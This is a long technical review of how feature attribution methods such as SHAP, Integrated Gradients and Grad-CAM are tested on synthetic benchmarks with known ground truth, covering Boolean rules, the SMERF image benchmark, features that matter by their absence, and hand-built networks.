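The case to explain, in bold, has all three guards closed, the power on and the light off. The three closed guards guarantee that the light is off, whether or not the power is on. Two closed guards are not enough, because opening the third with the power on would turn on the light. So the guards are relevant and the power is not.

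Against a uniform background, each guard scores −0.12 and the power scores 0.17. The light is on in 3 of the 16 combinations, so the average output starts at 3/16. Learning first that the power is on doubles the average to 3/8, a gain of 3/16. Learning it after one or two guards raises the average by 1/4, and learning it after all three adds nothing. These four positions are equally likely, so the power's score is the average of 3/16, 1/4, 1/4 and 0, which is 11/64, or about 0.17.

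These scores are a defensible way to divide credit. Having the power on pushes towards a lit warning, and the closed guards push against it with a combined score of −0.36, which outweighs the power's score. But someone who looks for the largest score to learn why the light is off will pick the power switch, and the light would stay off if that switch were flipped.

Huang and Marques-Silva proved that examples like this exist for every number of features from four upwards. In an earlier paper, *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), they checked all 65,536 yes-or-no rules on four features, at all 16 inputs. For 62% of the rules, an irrelevant feature outscores a relevant one in absolute value on at least one input, but this happens in only 10% of the combinations of rule and input (105,184 of 1,048,576). Cases where every irrelevant feature outscores every relevant one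 are far rarer, numbering a little over 1,500.

They also trained decision trees on six small benchmark datasets with yes-or-no features. The share of inputs with a misplaced irrelevant feature ranged from 3% to 59%. It was highest for mux6, which uses a conditional rule: two gate features select which of the other four counts.

Nobody has a comparable count for larger rules. For ten features, the proof guarantees at least $2^{247} - 1$ misleading rules, a tiny fraction of the $2^{1024}$ possible rules. This guarantee is also very loose. For four features, the same formula gives a minimum of one misleading rule, while the full count is 40,448. The true share of misleading rules on ten features could therefore be large or small.

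The standard of relevance can also be challenged, because a sufficient set must guarantee the output for every combination of the remaining features, including combinations that never occur. Even if hitters always appear with gloves, a hypothetical photograph of a hitter without one can determine which features count as relevant.

### Repairing the value function

Huang and Marques-Silva doubted in early 2023 that redefining the scores would be a practical fix. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) traces the problem entirely to the value function $v(S)$, which SHAP sets to the expected output given the features in $S$. Létoffé and colleagues' 2026 overview describes a corrected version in which $v(S)$ is 1 if the features in $S$ are sufficient to guarantee the output, and 0 otherwise. Adding an irrelevant feature never makes an insufficient set sufficient,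 so its score is always 0. Adding a relevant feature does so for at least one set, so its score is always positive.

On the warning light, the repair gives each guard 1/3 and the power 0. It also helps with the conditional bat classifier. When the hitter, glove and bat are all present, the glove now scores 2/3 and the hitter scores 1/6 instead of 0. But the bat also scores 1/6, so the scores don't distinguish the hitter, which is the gate, from the bat, which is an unused backup.

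The repaired scores are worse than SHAP with a uniform background at telling kinds of rule apart. When the hitter and the glove are both present, each scores 1/2 under AND, because only the pair is sufficient. Each also scores 1/2 under OR, because whichever is added first is sufficient alone. The scores under XOR are 1/2 each too, whereas SHAP gives the three rules different scores. The repaired scores are also never negative, so they can't show that a feature pushed against the output.

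Scores that are zero exactly for the irrelevant features can be hard to compute. For one class of logical circuits, ordinary Shapley values are quick to compute, but deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete. Since these scores would show which features are relevant, no fast method can compute them for every circuit in the class unless P = NP. Létoffé and colleagues identify families of classifiers for which exact calculation is feasible. They also propose a change to the SHAP software that removes some of the faults and barely affects its speed.

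### Correlated features and retraining

All these results assume a fixed model. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) study what happens when the model is retrained. They prove that if features are collinear (so correlated that one can largely stand in for another), no ranking of features by overall importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

"Complete" here means that the ranking puts every pair of features in order, with no ties. It has nothing to do with additivity to the output, which Bilodeau and colleagues call completeness. A faithful ranking follows the importance scores of the model it explains, and a stable one survives retraining with a different random seed. (Caraker and colleagues also describe the earlier theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. That is a misreading, since SHAP has both.)

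The proof takes four lines and has been checked with the proof assistant Lean. Suppose a lender's data include income and the ratio of debt to income, which carry much of the same information. Training can produce one model that relies more on income and another, about equally accurate, that relies more on the ratio. A faithful ranking puts income first for the first model and the ratio first for the second. A stable ranking must be the same for both models, and a complete ranking cannot contain ties, so a ranking that is both stable and complete is wrong about one of the models.

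The type of model affects how unevenly importance is split between two correlated features. Gradient boosting builds small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it, and the feature that happens to be used first absorbs most of the shared signal. In an idealized version of boosting, that feature's importance is $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times the other's, where $\rho$ is the correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.9 the ratio is about 5, and training with a different random seed can reverse which feature scores higher. In random forests, which train their trees independently, the two features' scores converge as the number of trees grows.

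The theorem is not evidence that attribution misdescribes any particular model. Caraker and colleagues stress that SHAP computes the right values for each model and that the differences come from the models themselves. Their figure of a 50% chance that the order flips applies to interchangeable features. If one feature carries clearly more signal than the other, the order can be quite stable. They found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed, so the problem is common, but that figure doesn't measure the share of feature pairs affected within each dataset.

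Their remedy is to average the SHAP importances of at least 25 separately trained models, which brings the chance of a flip below 1% and reports interchangeable features as tied. But the average may not describe any single model. If half the models rely only on the hitter and half only on the glove, the two features receive equal importance, just as they would if every model required both.

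## Image models trained to follow a known rule

An image classifier has thousands of inputs and learns its rule from examples, so nobody can work out its correct saliency map by hand. Several groups have built training sets in which a model can do well only by using particular parts of the picture. If the trained model does well, they know which parts a faithful map should highlight. The earlier tests of this kind used a single planted feature.

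### One planted feature

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted cut-out objects such as dogs and backpacks into photographs of places such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Each of ten objects appeared equally often in each of ten scenes. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. When they removed the objects, the scene network stayed at about 95% accuracy, while the object network fell to chance, 10%. Replacing the scene with grey had the reverse effect. A dog therefore matters far more to the object network, and a faithful attribution map should highlight it more strongly for that network than for the scene network.

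Among the saliency methods, Grad-CAM showed this difference most clearly. In a related test, Yang and Kim trained a series of scene networks in which a dog appeared in every picture of one scene type, then two, and so on up to all ten. The dog reveals less about the scene as more scene types include it. Grad-CAM's score for the dog fell accordingly. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, did badly because it kept highlighting the dog's outline.

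Yang and Kim also tested for false positives. A pasted dog is less useful for classifying the scene than the patch of bedroom it covers, so that region should score lower with the dog than without it. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient gave it a lower score most often. In another test, Yang and Kim adjusted a dog-shaped patch until adding it to a picture barely changed the network's output. Most methods other than Grad-CAM and the plain gradient still scored the patch much higher than the scenery it replaced in over 80% of pictures. Integrated Gradients and input times gradient multiply by pixel values, so a conspicuous patch can raise their scores even when it has no effect on the output.

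These tests establish only which of two networks, or which of two regions, should get more attribution. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues went further in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020). They trained a classifier for dogs and birds on pictures whose background always matched the animal, and concluded that the methods could diagnose its reliance on the background. But Zhou, Booth and colleagues trained a model on the same data in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) and found that it could reach high accuracy from the animal alone, so a map that highlighted the animal might have been right.

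To solve this problem, Zhou and colleagues collected photographs of easily confused bird species, labelled each one at random, and added an artefact to every photograph with a positive label. The artefact was a watermark, blurring, pixel noise, or a change in brightness or hue. The rest of the picture carries no information about the label, so a model that labels over 95% of new pictures correctly must be using the artefact. Of 100 models, 70 reached that level.

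For those models, nearly all the attribution should fall inside the region that the artefact can change. None of the five methods achieved this consistently. SHAP came closest, with an average of 69% of its attribution in regions that covered 40% of the picture, compared with the 40% expected from a map of random values.

The methods often detected a watermark's presence better than its absence. A negative picture in this test has no watermark, so the model's evidence is an ordinary patch of the photograph. Zhou and colleagues warn that saliency maps may mislead people about why a model gives a negative output. This problem is worse when the rule involves several objects.

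### Twelve kinds of picture and seven rules

Kim and colleagues built their benchmark, SMERF, to test rules about more than one object. Its pictures are 64 by 64 pixels, with up to three white objects on a black background: a letter (A or B), a large box of 10 by 10 pixels and a small box of 4 by 4. The objects sit in random places and don't overlap. Kim and colleagues liken the small box to the hitter in the baseball photograph, the large box to the glove and the letter B to the bat.

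There are three options for the letter (A, B or none) and two for each box (present or absent), which makes twelve combinations. Kim and colleagues call the set of pictures showing one combination a bucket. They then label the buckets according to one of seven rules:

| Rule | Output |
|---|---|
| Large box | Positive if the large box is present |
| Letter | Positive for B, negative for A |
| Both boxes | Positive if both boxes are present |
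| Conditional 1 | With the small box present, positive if the large box is there too; otherwise follows the letter |
| Conditional 2 | With the large box present, positive if the small box is there too; otherwise follows the letter |
| Conditional 3 | With the small box present, follows the letter; otherwise positive if the large box is there |
| Conditional 4 | With the large box present, follows the letter; otherwise positive if the small box is there |

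The large-box and letter rules are simple because each depends on one object. "Both boxes" is an AND rule. Conditional 1 is the conditional bat classifier's rule, with the small box as the gate.

Kim and colleagues trained a separate convolutional network for each rule, on between 16,000 and 150,000 pictures. Some rules don't apply to every bucket. The letter rule, for instance, doesn't cover pictures without a letter, so its network isn't trained on those four buckets. Apart from such exclusions, every combination occurs in the training pictures.

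They then measured each network's accuracy separately in each bucket, on 400 or 500 new pictures, because an overall average can hide a wrong rule. With ten equally common buckets, a network that got every picture in one of them wrong would still be 90% accurate. The networks for the two simple rules were right on every test picture. The AND network scored at least 96.8% in every bucket. The conditional networks scored at or near 100% in most buckets, and their lowest score in any bucket was 90%. The networks therefore follow the intended rules closely, though not perfectly.

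### How SMERF scores a map

For each bucket, the rule determines which objects a map should highlight and which it should avoid. Under the AND rule, the map for a picture with both boxes and a letter should highlight the boxes but not the letter. Kim and colleagues measure the shares of the total attribution that fall on the relevant objects and on the irrelevant ones. The rest falls on the background.

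A map succeeds if more than half of its attribution is on the relevant objects. It fails outright if the irrelevant objects get more attribution than the relevant ones. Some maps do neither, because most of their attribution is on the background.

In the paper's worked example, every pixel of a relevant object scores 1, every pixel of an irrelevant object scores 0.8, and each background pixel scores 0.001. The relevant share is 0.75 and the irrelevant share 0.24, so the map succeeds. Intersection over union, a standard measure for pointing games, would hide the irrelevant object's high scores. It keeps only the 247 highest-scoring pixels, the same number as the relevant object contains, and checks how well they overlap with that object. All 247 lie on the relevant object, so the map gets a perfect score.

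The example also shows a weakness of the shares, which is that they favor larger objects. The relevant object is only a quarter brighter per pixel, and most of its lead comes from being larger. In SMERF, the large box has 100 pixels and the small box 16, so a map that lit both evenly would put 86% of its attribution on the large box, whatever the model was doing. Kim and colleagues partly address this by also comparing average attribution per pixel. On that measure, the relevant object always scored higher under the large-box rule but occasionally scored lower under the letter rule. Under the complex rules (AND and the four conditional ones), it scored lower by much wider margins in some buckets.

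### Results for simple and complex rules

The tests covered 15 methods and variants, including Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, Grad-CAM, DeepSHAP (a version of SHAP for neural networks) and four forms of LRP. For the simple rules, most methods put more than half of their attribution on the relevant object, averaged over buckets. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Guided Backpropagation and DeConvNet (an older method related to Guided Backpropagation) did not.

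Even under the simple rules, the scores worsened as the images contained more objects. When a letter appeared alongside the large box, part of the attribution shifted from the box to the letter, although the letter did not affect the output. Standard DeepLIFT was the only method that succeeded in every bucket that Kim and colleagues counted for both simple rules.

All the methods did worse on the complex rules. Integrated Gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT stayed around the threshold on average, while Grad-CAM and DeepSHAP dropped further. No method's average intersection over union reached 0.5. Across the five complex rules, a method succeeded in every counted bucket only once, when LRP-ε, a form of LRP, was applied to the AND rule.

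That success rests on only two buckets, because the success rate covers only buckets that contain both a relevant and an irrelevant object. For the AND rule, these are the picture with both boxes and an A and the picture with both boxes and a B. LRP-ε passed both, and every other method failed at least one. The other rules have between four and six such buckets.

Results also varied greatly between buckets. Under Conditional 2, most methods succeeded when the letter was relevant and the small box irrelevant, but all of them failed when the large box was present, which makes the letter irrelevant. Thirteen of the 15 methods scored lowest on pictures with a B and a large box, where most methods highlighted the letter more than the box. Size may explain part of this pattern. A legible letter covers far more than the small box's 16 pixels, so a map that highlighted every object evenly would pass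 when the letter was relevant and the small box was the only irrelevant object.

Size can't explain the whole gap between simple and complex rules, though. In a picture with a letter and both boxes, the relevant area is 100 pixels under the large-box rule and 116 under the AND rule, so evenly highlighted objects would score slightly better under AND. Yet DeepLIFT passed all such pictures under the large-box rule and not under AND.

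Part of the drop on conditional rules comes from what the methods are designed to measure. Under Conditional 1, a picture with a B and both boxes has the same structure as the bat classifier's photograph of a hitter, a glove and a bat. If a picture without a letter is treated like one with an A, both Shapley values and Integrated Gradients give the gate 0 and the other two objects 1/2 each. SMERF counts the letter's 1/2 as irrelevant because the model is on the other branch of the rule. The relevant share is then exactly 0.5, so the map misses the threshold even though the method computed its scores correctly.

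Under the AND rule, by contrast, the letter never affects the output, so its exact Shapley value is 0 and the two boxes get all the credit. Attribution on the letter is therefore an error by the methods' own standard as well as by SMERF's. This makes the AND results cleaner evidence that something goes wrong in trained networks beyond what follows from the arithmetic of small rules, although they rest on only two buckets.

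### Other networks and backgrounds

The networks for complex rules had more layers than those for simple rules, because smaller networks couldn't learn the complex rules well. The extra layers might have caused the drop in scores. But Kim and colleagues repeated the tests with two larger standard networks, AlexNet and VGG16, and found the same drop in average and worst-case scores. They left DeepLIFT out of these tests because the software didn't support one type of layer.

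They also tested adversarially robust models, which are trained on inputs altered slightly to cause errors. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) had suggested that robustness makes gradients more faithful. Each of its test images contains one block with a handwritten digit and another with an uninformative square. The gradient highlighted both blocks for standard networks but only the digit for robust ones. The SMERF results partly confirm that robustness helps. Robust training improved the average scores of the gradient and SmoothGrad on the simple rules, but every method still did worse on the complex rules than on the simple ones.

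Finally, Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums. The networks still learned the rules, with accuracies between 93% and 99%, but the maps got worse. Every method's score in its worst bucket was now far below the threshold even for the simple rules, and lower still for the complex ones. Because a textured background can absorb attribution that a black one would not, a low score here may mean that the map is scattered rather than centred on the wrong object, but neither kind of map identifies the right object.

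### Telling the rules apart by eye

One figure in the paper shows Integrated Gradients maps for four pictures under the different rules. Every map highlights nearly every object. In one picture, the large box looks most important under several rules, including the letter rule, which doesn't use the box. Maps from the gradient, LRP and DeepLIFT are similar.

Kim and colleagues conclude that someone who didn't already know the rule would struggle to infer it from the maps. In their conference slides, they show maps from four models and ask whether any of the models relies only on the letter. Two of them do. On their poster, they head the result "Users' Difficulty in Understanding Models", but no users took part. The conclusion is based on their own reading of a few examples, and only experiments with participants can show how well people do. Maps that look alike may also differ in their exact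 numbers, and SMERF's scores show that they sometimes do.

### When the evidence is something missing

SMERF's standard of correctness has a gap because a map can highlight only objects that are in the picture. Under the AND rule, a picture with only the large box is negative because the small box is missing. SMERF therefore lists no relevant object and leaves the bucket of such pictures out of the success rate. It includes similar buckets under the conditional rules.

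Consider Conditional 1 and a picture with an A and the small box. In baseball terms, there is a hitter but no glove. The output is negative because the small box is present and the large box isn't. SMERF's correct map highlights the small box and avoids the letter. Changing one thing at a time gives a different impression:

| Change to the picture | Output |
|---|---|
| None | Negative |
| Remove the small box | Negative |
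| Remove the letter | Negative |
| Replace A with B | Negative |
| Add the large box | **Positive** |

Removing the one object that the map should highlight doesn't change the output, because the model then uses the letter, and the letter A also gives a negative output. Only the large box would change the output, and no map can highlight it because it isn't in this picture.

Under Huang and Marques-Silva's test, a feature is relevant if it belongs to a minimal set of facts that guarantees the output. The negative output here has two such sets. One consists of the small box's presence and the large box's absence, and the other of the letter A and the large box's absence. The small box and the letter each belong to one set, so they are equally relevant by this test, but SMERF requires one to be bright and the other dark.

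This case isn't unusual. The four conditional rules have 20 buckets that count towards the success rate. In 12 of them, an absent object determines which branch the rule takes or what that branch outputs, so the "correct" map omits part of the rule. In 10 of the 20, the object to avoid would have produced the same output through the other branch, so that object is relevant by Huang and Marques-Silva's test.

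This weakens SMERF's results on conditional rules but doesn't overturn them. Thirteen methods did worst on Conditional 2 pictures with a B and the large box, where the letter is irrelevant by both standards. The output must be negative because the large box is present and the small box is absent, and a B would have pointed to a positive output.

Zhou and colleagues had avoided the problem in their own test by counting attribution as correct anywhere an artefact could have appeared, even in pictures without one. For example, if a watermark can appear only along the top or bottom edge, a map that highlights the empty top edge is counted as correct. SMERF's boxes can appear almost anywhere, so when a box is missing, there is no particular place for a map to highlight.

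Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, studied this kind of evidence more generally. They say a neuron encodes the absence of an object if adding the object lowers the neuron's activation. A network can do this with a negative connection from whatever detects the object, plus some other source of positive activation. They trained a tiny network to tell pictures with a green pixel from pictures without one, making sure the number of other pixels gave no clue to the answer. For a picture without green, Integrated Gradients highlighted the red and blue pixels, which supply the positive activation, but didn't show that the missing green pixel mattered.

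Their remedy is to explain the same output on pictures from other classes. When they computed the attribution for "no green pixel" on a picture that contained one, the green pixel got a negative score. In the SMERF example, this would mean explaining the negative output on a picture that also contains the large box. The remedy works only if such pictures are available, and Hesse and colleagues caution that a negative score doesn't guarantee that the model encodes the feature's absence. A single attribution map also wouldn't show that the large box matters only when the small box is present.

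Checking only whether a model uses features that are present can miss its reliance on their absence, as an experiment with skin photographs shows. Hesse and colleagues added a colourful patch to every benign training image and to no malignant ones. They then applied a common correction that penalizes attribution on the patch when explaining the benign output. This reduced the patch's share of the attribution in benign images with a patch from 40% to 8%, so the model seemed to have stopped using it. But when the researchers put patches on malignant images instead, the model got only 17% of those right, because it still treated the lack of a patch as a sign of malignancy.

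Also penalizing the patch's influence on the malignant output raised that figure to 43%. The patch clearly still affected the model, which got 88% of malignant images right without a patch. Hesse and colleagues call the model largely debiased, and on images without patches it matched a model trained on unbiased data.

Ordinary classifiers also use the absence of features as evidence. Hesse and colleagues took the pictures that most strongly activated each neuron or channel near the end of a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and pasted in a patch of the kind that activated it least. In ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, these patches lowered the activation from 0.18 to 0.03 on average, while random patches lowered it only to 0.16. Many of the inhibiting patches they examined came from closely related classes, such as another breed of dog, which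 makes sense because ruling out similar breeds is a good way to identify the right one.

### Vision transformers

SMERF's networks are all convolutional, while many current image models are vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and combine information from them using a mechanism called attention. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 attribution methods on one convolutional network and seven transformers of various designs, all with the same 1,000 photographs.

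The methods' rankings on different networks were only weakly related. Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods by how often the brightest pixel in the heatmap fell within a box drawn around the object. The rank correlation between pairs of networks averaged 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Grad-CAM's brightest pixel fell in the box in 98% of photographs for the convolutional network. For one transformer with a form of attention that needs less computation, it did so in only 55%, below the roughly 61% expected from a random point. The researchers attribute the misplaced peak to the last layer's features, which were spread more evenly over the picture in that family of transformers.

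They also checked how much of the attribution fell within the object's exact outline. Grad-CAM maps that had scored 100% with the box had 51% to 60% of their attribution on the object. No method they tested this way exceeded 60% on any network, compared with 18% for a random map.

These scores come from a pointing game, and nobody knows which rules the eight networks follow, so the scores don't show which maps are faithful. The rankings are more informative, because they show that a method's success on one architecture is weak evidence of its success on another. That applies to SMERF too. For example, LRP-ε's success on the AND rule is weak evidence of how it would do on a transformer trained to follow the same rule. The eight networks also ranged from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, so the comparison can't separate the effect of architecture from that of size.

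Nishankar and colleagues name benchmarks with known causes as a next step, in particular *FunnyBirds* (2023). It contains computer-generated pictures of 50 invented bird species, each with a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail. Researchers can remove a part without blanking out pixels and see how the output changes, which tells them what a model relies on. Unlike SMERF, *FunnyBirds* doesn't fix in advance how the model should combine the parts.

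## Logical formulas and hand-built networks

Logical formulas avoid two problems with testing attribution methods on images. A formula with 12 true-or-false inputs has only $2^{12} = 4096$ possible cases, so researchers can run a network on all of them, which is impossible with pictures. A method can also give credit to an input for being false, whereas SMERF's maps couldn't highlight a missing object.

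### Twelve true-or-false inputs

*Evaluation of Post-hoc XAI Approaches Through Synthetic Tabular Data* (Tritscher, Ring and colleagues, 2020) tested eight attribution methods on networks that had learned simple formulas. According to the University of Würzburg's *XAI Evaluation Datasets* page, where the data is published, each dataset has 12 inputs and contains every combination of their values once. Only the first few inputs determine the label (for XOR, the first two). Each row lists the inputs that a correct explanation should pick out.

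An input counts as relevant if it is decisive for the part of the formula it feeds into. In "true AND false", the false input is relevant because changing it would make the result true. By this standard, Tritscher and colleagues found that the methods often failed on even basic relationships.

Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025), in *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*, repeated the experiment. They counted how often the highest-scoring inputs exactly matched the relevant ones:

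| Method | AND | OR | XOR | Two XORs joined by AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 96% | 81% | 83% | 73% |
| Shapley value sampling | 88% | 88% | 69% | 54% |
| Gradient | 84% | 74% | 68% | 77% |
| Input times gradient | 14% | 64% | 20% | 31% |
| KernelSHAP | 7% | 5% | 2% | 1% |

Shapley value sampling matched the relevant inputs of AND 88% of the time, while KernelSHAP matched them only 7% of the time. Both methods estimate Shapley values, so the gap most likely comes from how the two programs sample combinations of inputs. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues ran both programs from Captum, a popular attribution library, at its default settings. Other groups whose tests appear below also used Captum's KernelSHAP, so its poor results in those tests are weak evidence against Shapley values.

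### Degree of responsibility

Listing inputs as relevant or irrelevant leaves no room for degrees. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues instead grade the methods against the degree of responsibility, a measure that Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed in 2004. To find it for one input, look for the fewest other inputs that one must change first, leaving the output as it is, so that changing this input then changes the output. If that number is $k$, then

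$$\text{responsibility} = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

If no such set of changes exists, the responsibility is 0.

In the photograph with a hitter and a glove, removing the glove by itself changes the output under AND, so $k = 0$ and the glove's responsibility is 1. Under OR, removing the glove changes the output only if the hitter has also been removed, so $k = 1$ and the glove's responsibility is 1/2. The hitter has the same values. Responsibility therefore distinguishes AND from OR, while Shapley values and Integrated Gradients give the two rules identical scores. It doesn't distinguish AND from XOR, because removing either object by itself also changes the output under XOR.

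The conditional bat classifier relies on the glove if there is a hitter and on the bat otherwise. When all three are present, removing the glove changes the output, so the glove's responsibility is 1. Removing the hitter changes the output only if the bat is also gone, and removing the bat changes it only if the hitter is also gone, so each has a responsibility of 1/2. The hitter, which determines whether the classifier relies on the glove or the bat, no longer scores 0, but it scores the same as the bat, which the classifier doesn't use here.

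For their main test, Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues generated ten random formulas for each size from three to ten variables and trained a network to 100% accuracy on each. Some formulas used only AND and OR, while others could also include NOT and XOR. The researchers measured how far each method's scores were from the true responsibilities using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match. At ten variables, the averages were:

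| Method | AND and OR only | With NOT and XOR |
|---|---|---|
| B-ReX | 0.046 | 0.072 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.072 | 0.109 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.075 | 0.105 |
| Gradient | 0.146 | 0.122 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.175 | 0.269 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.206 | 0.303 |
| Input times gradient | 0.487 | 0.342 |

The researchers designed B-ReX themselves to approximate the degree of responsibility, so its win shows that it estimates responsibility well, but is little evidence about whether an explanation should report responsibility. B-ReX splits the inputs into groups, masks combinations of groups, and looks for the smallest combination that makes the output depend on a given group. It then gives that group a score of $1/(k+1)$, with $k$ now counting groups, and repeats the process within that group. On the older measure from the first table, B-ReX scored at least 98% on AND, OR and XOR, but 64% on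 the two XORs joined by AND, behind both the gradient and DeepLIFT.

The divergence also discards the most useful part of the measure. It compares probability distributions, so the scores have to be rescaled to sum to 1. Rescaling turns both AND's responsibilities of (1, 1) and OR's of (1/2, 1/2) into (1/2, 1/2), so a method can get a perfect grade without distinguishing the two rules.

### Needed inputs against irrelevant ones

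A less demanding test checks only whether the inputs a network needs score higher than inputs that can't matter. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2024), in *Saliency Methods are Encoders*, built the ANDOR family of datasets for this test and evaluated 12 methods on nine of them. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, extended the test to 21 datasets and 14 methods, training 404,880 networks in all.

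In a typical ANDOR dataset, two inputs feed an AND gate, two feed an OR gate, two feed an XOR gate, and two feed nothing. A final AND, OR or XOR gate combines the three results into one output. Other versions have three inputs per gate, inputs with four possible values, or only one or two gates.

The 404,880 networks were small convolutional networks and small transformers. Most were copies retrained on masked data for a later part of the test. About three quarters of the originals classified every held-out case correctly, and the main results cover only these.

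The main measure is the share of cases in which a needed input scores below at least one irrelevant input. The needed inputs are a smallest set that settles the output. When an AND gate is true, both of its inputs are needed. When an OR gate has two true inputs, either one is enough, so a method passes if it ranks at least one of them above the irrelevant inputs. For example, if the two gate inputs score 0.5 and 0 and an irrelevant input scores 0.1, the method passes for "true OR true" but fails for "true AND true".

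With AND as the final gate, the output is true in only 24 of the 256 cases, so a plain average would mostly reflect the false ones. Schwenke and Atzmueller therefore also averaged the failure rates of the two outputs. These are the class-balanced results for some of the methods:

| Method | Cases with a needed input ranked too low |
|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 26% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 28% |
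| DeepLIFT | 32% |
| Feature permutation | 35% |
| KernelSHAP | 45% |
| Grad-CAM | 46% |
| SHAP-IQ | 52% |
| LRP for transformers, with a summary token | 53% |

Guided Grad-CAM combines Grad-CAM with Guided Backpropagation. Feature permutation shuffles one feature's values among the examples and records how the output changes. SHAP-IQ estimates Shapley-style scores for combinations of features as well as single ones.

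The scores do carry information. With two irrelevant inputs, random scores would fail two thirds of the time when one particular input is needed and five sixths of the time when two are needed. But even the best method failed in about a quarter of cases, although the formulas were simple enough to write on one line.

Schwenke and Atzmueller also evaluated the methods generously. A negative score could mean "irrelevant" or "counts against this output", so they tried keeping negative scores, setting them to zero, and dropping the minus sign, then used whichever option gave each method the fewest failures. For Integrated Gradients, that was dropping the minus sign. The exact ranking of the methods is less reliable than the overall failure rates, because some methods ran on only one of the two types of network.

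All the methods had trouble with XOR gates. One likely reason is that the inputs' effects cancel in "true XOR true", giving both a Shapley value of 0 against an all-false baseline, so any irrelevant input with a positive score outranks them. Schwenke and Atzmueller suspect that XOR is rare in images and text, where an object is usually a combination of parts (AND) that can appear in several forms or places (OR). They did not measure how often trained models use XOR. Integrated Gradients did best overall on the datasets with both AND and OR gates.

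### Answers hidden in the masks

Schwenke and Atzmueller used the retrained networks to check whether the highest-scoring inputs were enough to work out the output. For each case, they masked every input that scored no higher than the highest-scoring irrelevant one and trained a new network on the rest. They compared its accuracy with what could be deduced from the unmasked values by logic alone.

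The new networks exceeded the logical limit on performance by between 22 percentage points, for Integrated Gradients, and 54, for Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM. Informed guessing explains part of this gap, since an AND gate with two masked inputs is more often false than true. After accounting for such guesses, the gap was still 14 points for Integrated Gradients and 21 for Grad-CAM. It was smallest for feature permutation, at 4.

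The rest of the information has to come from the pattern of masks. For example, a method might rank the first input highest whenever the output is true and the second input highest whenever it is false. After masking, the position of the one unmasked input reveals the output, regardless of that input's value. A network can easily learn this code, but a person who reads the scores as measures of importance will miss it.

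Schwenke and Atzmueller also looked for cases where the retrained network gave different answers for the same visible relevant inputs. This can happen only if the irrelevant inputs, or their masks, carry information about the answer. The rate of such cases ranged from 6% for KernelSHAP to 31% for standard LRP, and every method produced them on the datasets with all three kinds of gate. High accuracy after retraining is therefore poor evidence that a method found the right inputs.

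Second-order scores, which are assigned to pairs of inputs, summarized the rule somewhat better than scores for single inputs. For each class, the researchers averaged the scores that each input value received, then classified new cases by adding up these averages. With scores from a transformer's attention weights, this classifier matched the network's output 60% of the time using single inputs and 76% using pairs. For Integrated Gradients, the figures were 50% and 63%.

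Every method improved with pairs, including Integrated Gradients, which doesn't produce pair scores. For such methods, Schwenke and Atzmueller copied each input's score to every pair containing it. So at least some of the improvement comes from a more flexible classifier, which can store a separate value for each combination, and not from better attribution. SHAP-IQ, which estimates the joint effects of pairs, reached only 61%.

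### Networks with hand-set weights

All these tests, like the earlier one with dogs and birds, assume that a network that gives the right answers has learned the intended rule. As a counterexample, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, designed images in which objects at the centre and at the edge both determined the label. A network reached 100% accuracy on its training images using only the objects at the edge. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) raises the same problem with benchmarks for tabular data, many of which define the right explanation without reference to the model.

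The remedy is to skip training and set the weights by hand. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, did this for a set of small networks, each of which isolates one kind of behaviour, much as a software engineer tests one function at a time. They also trained ordinary networks on the same data for comparison. Each cell below gives the mean squared error of the scores on the hand-built network, then on the trained ones:

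| Method | AND | OR | Gated weights | Cancelling features | Meaningful zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 / 0.044 | 0.000 / 0.034 | 0.000 / 0.084 | 0.175 / 0.060 | 0.000 / 0.345 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 / 0.045 | 0.000 / 0.033 | 0.000 / 0.089 | 0.175 / 0.061 | 0.000 / 0.351 |
| Input times gradient | 0.094 / 0.066 | 3.287 / 0.066 | 0.000 / 0.124 | 0.175 / 0.108 | 11.899 / 0.953 |
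| Shapley value sampling | 0.010 / 0.045 | 0.010 / 0.034 | 0.073 / 0.074 | 0.055 / 0.068 | 0.000 / 0.218 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.355 / 0.187 | 0.352 / 0.180 | 0.128 / 0.131 | 0.470 / 0.574 | 0.000 / 0.301 |
| LIME | 0.064 / 0.072 | 0.064 / 0.063 | 0.099 / 0.104 | 0.179 / 0.253 | 0.000 / 0.247 |

The AND and OR networks have ten inputs, coded as −1 or 1, and output −1 or 1. The correct scores come from comparing each case with a baseline that gives the opposite output: all false if the output is true, and all true if it is false. The inputs that differ from the baseline share the change in output equally, so if five differ, each should get 2/5. On random cases, giving every input a score of 0 would produce an average error of about 0.09. KernelSHAP's average error of 0.355 is almost four times as large, which again suggests noisy sampling.

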